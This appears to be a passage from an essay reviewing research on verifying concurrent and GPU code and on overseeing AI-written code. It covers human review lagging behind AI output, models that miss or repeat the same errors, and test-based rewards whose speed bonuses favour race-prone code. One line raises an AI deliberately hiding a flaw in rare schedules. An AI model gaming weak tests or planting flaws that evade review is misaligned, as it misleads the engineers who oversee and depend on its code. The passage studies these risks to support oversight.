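**Specification.** A proof that the counter never goes down can be valid even if the program loses increments. RustBelt's lemmas cover safety, so they don't guarantee that a program using Rust's locks is free of deadlocks. In LARK, an agent translates the reference program into Lean. No proof covers the translation, so the researchers compare the two versions on random inputs. Testing works better here than on concurrent code because the reference program describes a calculation and has no schedules for tests to miss.

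**Hardware.** LARK's description of each GPU operation could be wrong, so the researchers checked every one against a real GPU on random inputs. They found that they had defined an instruction as e^x when it actually calculates 2^x. Lean would have accepted proofs based on the wrong definition, but those proofs would not have described a real GPU. LARK also assumes unlimited memory, so its theorem doesn't rule out writes beyond the memory a program has set aside.

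**Arithmetic.** LARK and Volta calculate with exact numbers, while a GPU rounds. Their proofs therefore hold whatever the order of additions, but don't cover rounding errors or numbers too large for the GPU to store. A kernel with a LARK proof still needs tests like Shah and Shrestha's, with very large numbers, infinities and NaNs.

**The model must match the code.** Proofs in TLAPS-Bench are about TLA+ models, several of which came from Specula. The program with the faulty lock tests whether the lock is free, then takes it in a separate step. If a model merged these two steps, TLAPS would accept a proof that only one thread can hold the lock at a time. The proof would cover every schedule of the model, but the model would leave out the schedule that causes the failure.

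One way to narrow this gap is to prove properties of the code that actually runs. LARK uses a fixed program to translate the kernel's text directly into Lean, so no agent can leave out an inconvenient step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A proof about compiled code doesn't assume that the compiler translated the source correctly. It still needs a specification and a description of the processor, and security properties cover only part of what a program should do.

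**The checker.** Coq and Lean each check proofs with a small core, so people have less code to trust. TLAPS passes many steps to large automatic solvers, and a bug in one of them could cause it to accept a false proof. While preparing the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues found that TLAPS itself expanded one kind of definition incorrectly, and they rewrote the affected model to avoid the bug.

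## What follows for the oversight of AI-written code?

A software company could accept more AI-written code every year, see no rise in failures, and still be building up concurrency errors that nobody has noticed. The argument for this worry goes as follows:

1. Teams accept AI-written code mainly because it passes tests and review.
2. Passing tests says little about rare schedules.
3. People can't review code as fast as AI writes it.
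4. If a second model does the reviewing, it may miss the errors that the first one made.
5. So the amount of accepted code can grow while hidden errors accumulate.

The arithmetic of repeated test runs supports the claim that tests can miss these errors. There is good evidence that human review has become less thorough, at least at one company. Different models miss some of the same errors, although a second model still catches a fair number. No published study seems to have measured whether hidden races are accumulating, and the usual measures of software quality would hardly show it if they were.

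### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and about 90% of all pull requests were labelled as AI-authored.

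The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The last two columns of the table apply the reported shares to that growth:

| | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Of every 100 before | Of the 310 that replaced them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| No person reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
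| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

The number of changes that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold, even though people were commenting on more changes than before.

None of this showed up in the company's quality figures. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one (*reverts*) fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such short-term measures miss defects and incidents.

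This was one company, with unlimited AI budgets and a public target. The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that in projects run by AI developers, a person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few heavy users probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%, though it had been only about 50% for the same kind of contributor in early 2024. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by people together with AI were closed without explicit review.

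### Would reverts reveal a race?

A race raises the revert count only if, before the study ends, it causes a failure, somebody traces the failure to the right change, and that person reverts the change instead of writing a fix.

The Linux concurrency bugs that Gong and colleagues could date lasted 1,258 days on average. As a rough model, suppose that hidden races last that long on average and that every race has the same chance of being found each day. The share found within t days is then 1 − e^(−t/1258), which is about 1% after two weeks, 2% after 30 days and 21% after 300 days.

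Suppose that 1% of changes used to contain a race and that AI doubled this to 2%. The share of changes fixed within 30 days would rise by about 0.02 percentage points, too little to notice. People may well find races in a busy web service sooner than they find kernel bugs, but they would have to find them many times sooner before we could learn much from two weeks of fixes. But the 1,258-day average covers only bugs that people have found, so the true average is probably longer.

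Hidden races can also build up even if AI makes errors no more often than people do. Suppose a large company introduces ten races a month, then doubles its code output at the same error rate and introduces twenty. Over the next ten months it adds 100 extra races, and under the same model about 89 of them would still be undiscovered at the end. In the long run, the number of hidden races settles at the number introduced per month times the average number of months a race stays hidden, so it would double from about 410 to about 830.

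Evidence on follow-up fixes to AI-written code in general is less reassuring. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that later pull requests corrected 3.68% of agents' merged changes within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's over the same period in 2025. Within the same repositories, the odds of such a correction were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

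The more reassuring result of Mazloomzadeh and colleagues comes from the same public collection of agents' pull requests, but their study covers only Python projects and has no 30-day limit on fixes, so both results can be right. Neither study counted races. Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came in the first week, so these fixes probably concern mistakes that show up quickly.

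### How many races get past a reviewer?

If 10% of changes contained a race and a reviewer missed 40% of those races, 4% of all changes would pass review with a race. A second reviewer who also missed 40%, independently of the first, would cut this to 1.6%.

The 10% is only an assumption. The 40% is, if anything, generous to AI reviewers. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, and one review by that model plus one by another found 56.7%. (These were not races, and the study is small, with some records that Song could not verify.)

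A reviewer with the same weaknesses as the author will do worse than its average detection rate suggests, because the author has already avoided the mistakes that both find easy to see. For example, if half of all potential races are easy to spot and half are hard, a model might overlook 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, or 40% overall. When the model writes the code itself, it leaves in races at those same rates, so seven out of eight remaining races are hard. If it then reviews that code, it misses 1/8 × 10% + 7/8 × 70% = 62.5% of them. If 10% of finished changes contain a race, 6.3% of all changes pass review with one, compared with 4% at the average miss rate.

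### Do different models make the same mistakes?

AI-written solutions to the same problem fail the same tests much more often than chance would explain. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems and discarded solutions that failed basic tests. If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, they should share 6 × 5 / 30 = 1 failure on average by chance. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, 72% did.

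Part of this overlap arises because some tests are harder than others for every program. The overlap still limits the value of having several programs vote on the answer. Voting among five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% when all five came from the same model.

Newer coding agents show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 programs that agents from several companies wrote from one specification, a decision procedure for missile defence. Every program had passed 200 tests. On a million further inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

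Voting still cut average failures here from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three. The problem is not limited to AI, since programs that 27 human programmers wrote from the same specification in a 1986 experiment also failed together too often.

Using a model from another company to review the code may add little independence. On standard tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This rate was only about two points higher when the models came from the same company, and more accurate models agreed on their errors more often. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also finds strongly correlated errors when small models estimate quantities, with no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families.

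All these experiments involve questions or programs without concurrency. Different models could just as easily make the same mistake about when a lock is necessary, but no study seems to have measured that.

### Is a second model worth having?

Often it is, but how good the reviewer is seems to matter more than whether it differs from the author. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review them without running the code. The reviewer could rewrite the program, and hidden tests judged the result:

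| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 corrected many of its own mistakes, so a model can find some of its own errors. Opus repaired three of its own programs and broke three others, so reviewing itself produced no net gain. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's programs, it repaired three and broke thirteen. In Song's experiment, the mixed pair of reviews was not significantly better than two reviews by the stronger outside model, so the mixed pair's advantage may have come from that model's ability.

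Xiang and colleagues could count the broken programs because their hidden tests exposed them. But if a reviewer moves a lock to the wrong place, ordinary tests will probably pass before and after the change, and nobody will know that the review did harm. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that models also tend to over-criticise correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse.

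### What training on tests rewards

Part of a coding model's training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many tasks and behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. For code, the reward usually comes from tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of this research, recommends running the code whenever there is something to check it against. A common reward is 1 if a program gives the expected output on every test and 0 otherwise. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) points out that this reward is reliable only when the test suite is complete.

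Testing concurrent code on every possible input would still not be enough, because the tests would also have to run the schedules that cause errors. Suppose a model writes one counter with a lock and one without, and the missing lock causes a failure in one test run in 10,000. The locked counter gets a reward of 1 every time, and the unlocked one gets 0.9999 on average. The rewards are the same on nearly every attempt, so they give the model almost no training signal to use the lock.

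A bonus for speed makes this worse, because locks take time. If p is the chance that the race spoils a run and b is the bonus for the faster program as a fraction of the basic reward, the unlocked counter earns (1 − p)(1 + b) on average, compared with 1 for the locked counter. The unlocked counter therefore earns more whenever b is greater than p/(1 − p). With p = 1/10,000, any bonus above roughly 0.01% of the basic reward favours the program with the race. *RLPF* (2026) describes a reward that adds speed bonuses to the reward for passing the tests, and its tasks include a parallel sum in OpenMP. On a task like that, the safety of the training depends on how reliably the test catches a missing atomic operation.

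No experiment seems to have tested whether such training makes models write more races. Models also learn about locks from books and human code, and some races make tests fail often enough for training to penalize them. In the PathFinder benchmark, GPT-5's code had as many races and deadlocks as the older GPT-4o's, although GPT-5 solved more problems. This hints that training mostly removed the errors that tests detect, but the counts are too rough to prove it.

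Models can also learn faults directly from their training data. The GPU kernels that gave Shah and Shrestha different results from run to run came from a collection of worked examples for a model to imitate.

Developers of models could add other checks to the reward. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) already compares test results with other signals, including warnings from a static checker, and a race detector's reports could be used in the same way. The reward would then penalise the unlocked counter even when the total is right, though not errors that the detector misses. Singh and colleagues asked four models to write parallel programs containing a data race, so that their training data would include plenty of bad examples.

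Rare schedules could also hide a flaw that a person or an AI system had put there on purpose.

### Replies to the argument

**People write these bugs too.** People wrote nearly all the old races in Linux, MySQL and Uber's code, and *LARK* found a harmless race in the widely read llm.c project. A fair test of AI would compare its error rate with that of people doing the same work, but nobody has published such a comparison for concurrency. If models make fewer of these errors per change than people do, replacing human authors with AI could reduce the total.

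The reply doesn't settle the matter, because the total number of errors also depends on how much code there is. A popular model may repeat the same mistake in thousands of projects. A person who wrote code can often explain later which lock protects what. When agents write a change and then fix it themselves, as they did for about 70% of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues verified, the team may have nobody who knows this.

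**Models now find old races**, which is probably the best reason for optimism. The number of hidden races depends on how many are introduced and how long they last. If AI doubles the number introduced and AI-run searches halve their lifetime, the total stays the same. OpenAI's October 2026 search of the Linux kernel cost about $1,300 for each flaw it found, which is cheap for a flaw that gives an attacker control of a machine.

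But somebody has to pay for the search and deal with the reports, and the kernel gets far more attention than an ordinary company's code. A search can also miss a serious race, as the first searches did in XFS.

**Most code is not concurrent**, so the 10% in the example is too high for software as a whole. If one change in twenty touches shared state and 10% of those contain a race, then 0.5% of all changes contain one, and 0.2% get past a reviewer who misses 40%. At that rate, about 390 of the 196,212 pull requests in He and colleagues' data would contain a race that the reviewer missed. Concurrent changes can also be hard to recognize. The JavaScript deposit function has no threads or locks, and an agent could introduce its error by adding one line that waits for a log entry.

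### What each response asks of people

Teams have several ways to reduce the risk, and they differ a good deal in the work they leave to people:

| Response | What people have to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Designs without shared state | Decide which part of the program owns each piece of data, and rewrite old code to match | Messages in a bad order; decisions based on outdated information |
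| Mandatory race detection | Write tests that exercise concurrent code, wait for slower runs and deal with the reports | Code that no test runs; race conditions without a data race |
| Schedule exploration | State what must always be true, and make the tests controllable | Untested inputs; missing or wrong assertions |
| Reviewing specifications instead of code | Judge whether the specification and its assumptions are right | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
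| Limits on delegation | Decide which code needs a human author or reviewer, and keep people who understand it | Ordinary human mistakes; slower work |

Designing code to avoid shared state takes the most thought at the start and the least afterwards. If each account belongs to a single task that finishes each request before starting the next, an agent can write most of the remaining code without thinking about locks. This helps less when the parts run on separate machines, because they can still act on outdated checks, as in the DynamoDB outage.

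Mandatory detection is the easiest measure to introduce because nobody has to write a specification. It does require people to act on the reports. Coding agents can draft repairs, but people still have to judge whether a repair removes the cause of the error.

Schedule exploration is harder work because somebody has to specify the rules the code must follow, such as that a balance never goes below zero or that a closed stream stays closed. An agent can suggest these rules, but if it also wrote the code, both may contain the same misunderstanding. For a person, checking ten short rules is much easier than reading a thousand lines of code to find a missing lock.

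Reviewers can go further by checking specifications instead of code. With LARK, experts check the description of the GPU once for each programming language, and people check the reference program and the layout of its data once for each task. Agents can then write any number of kernels for that task without anyone reading them. This saves reviewers' time but uses a lot of computing. Opus 5.5 processed an average of about 107 million input tokens (pieces of text) for each of the five complicated kernels. Two cheaper models each verified only 3 of 12 simple ones.

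Reviewers also have to notice what a proof leaves out. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote a kernel for every problem and proved that it calculates the right result. But each of these proofs covers a version of the kernel that runs one step at a time, and neither of the two models tested could prove thread safety for every problem. A reviewer who saw only the proof of the calculation might approve a kernel with a race.

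Limits on delegation take time from people who are already short of it. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of code that people no longer read. This could take less time than it sounds. People at the company they studied still wrote comments on about 65 of every 310 changes. If one change in twenty touches shared state, that is about 16 of every 310, so the same reviewers could read all of those closely and have time left for others.

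The difficulty is finding the 16. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 25% of developers already use AI to decide which changes deserve their attention, but a model that misses a race may also fail to flag the change as dangerous. A static analyser could flag every change to data that several threads use, and a rule like ESLint's could flag updates that span a pause. Both would raise many false alarms, but these matter less here than in bug reports, because each one only sends a person to read a change that some teams would have reviewed anyway.
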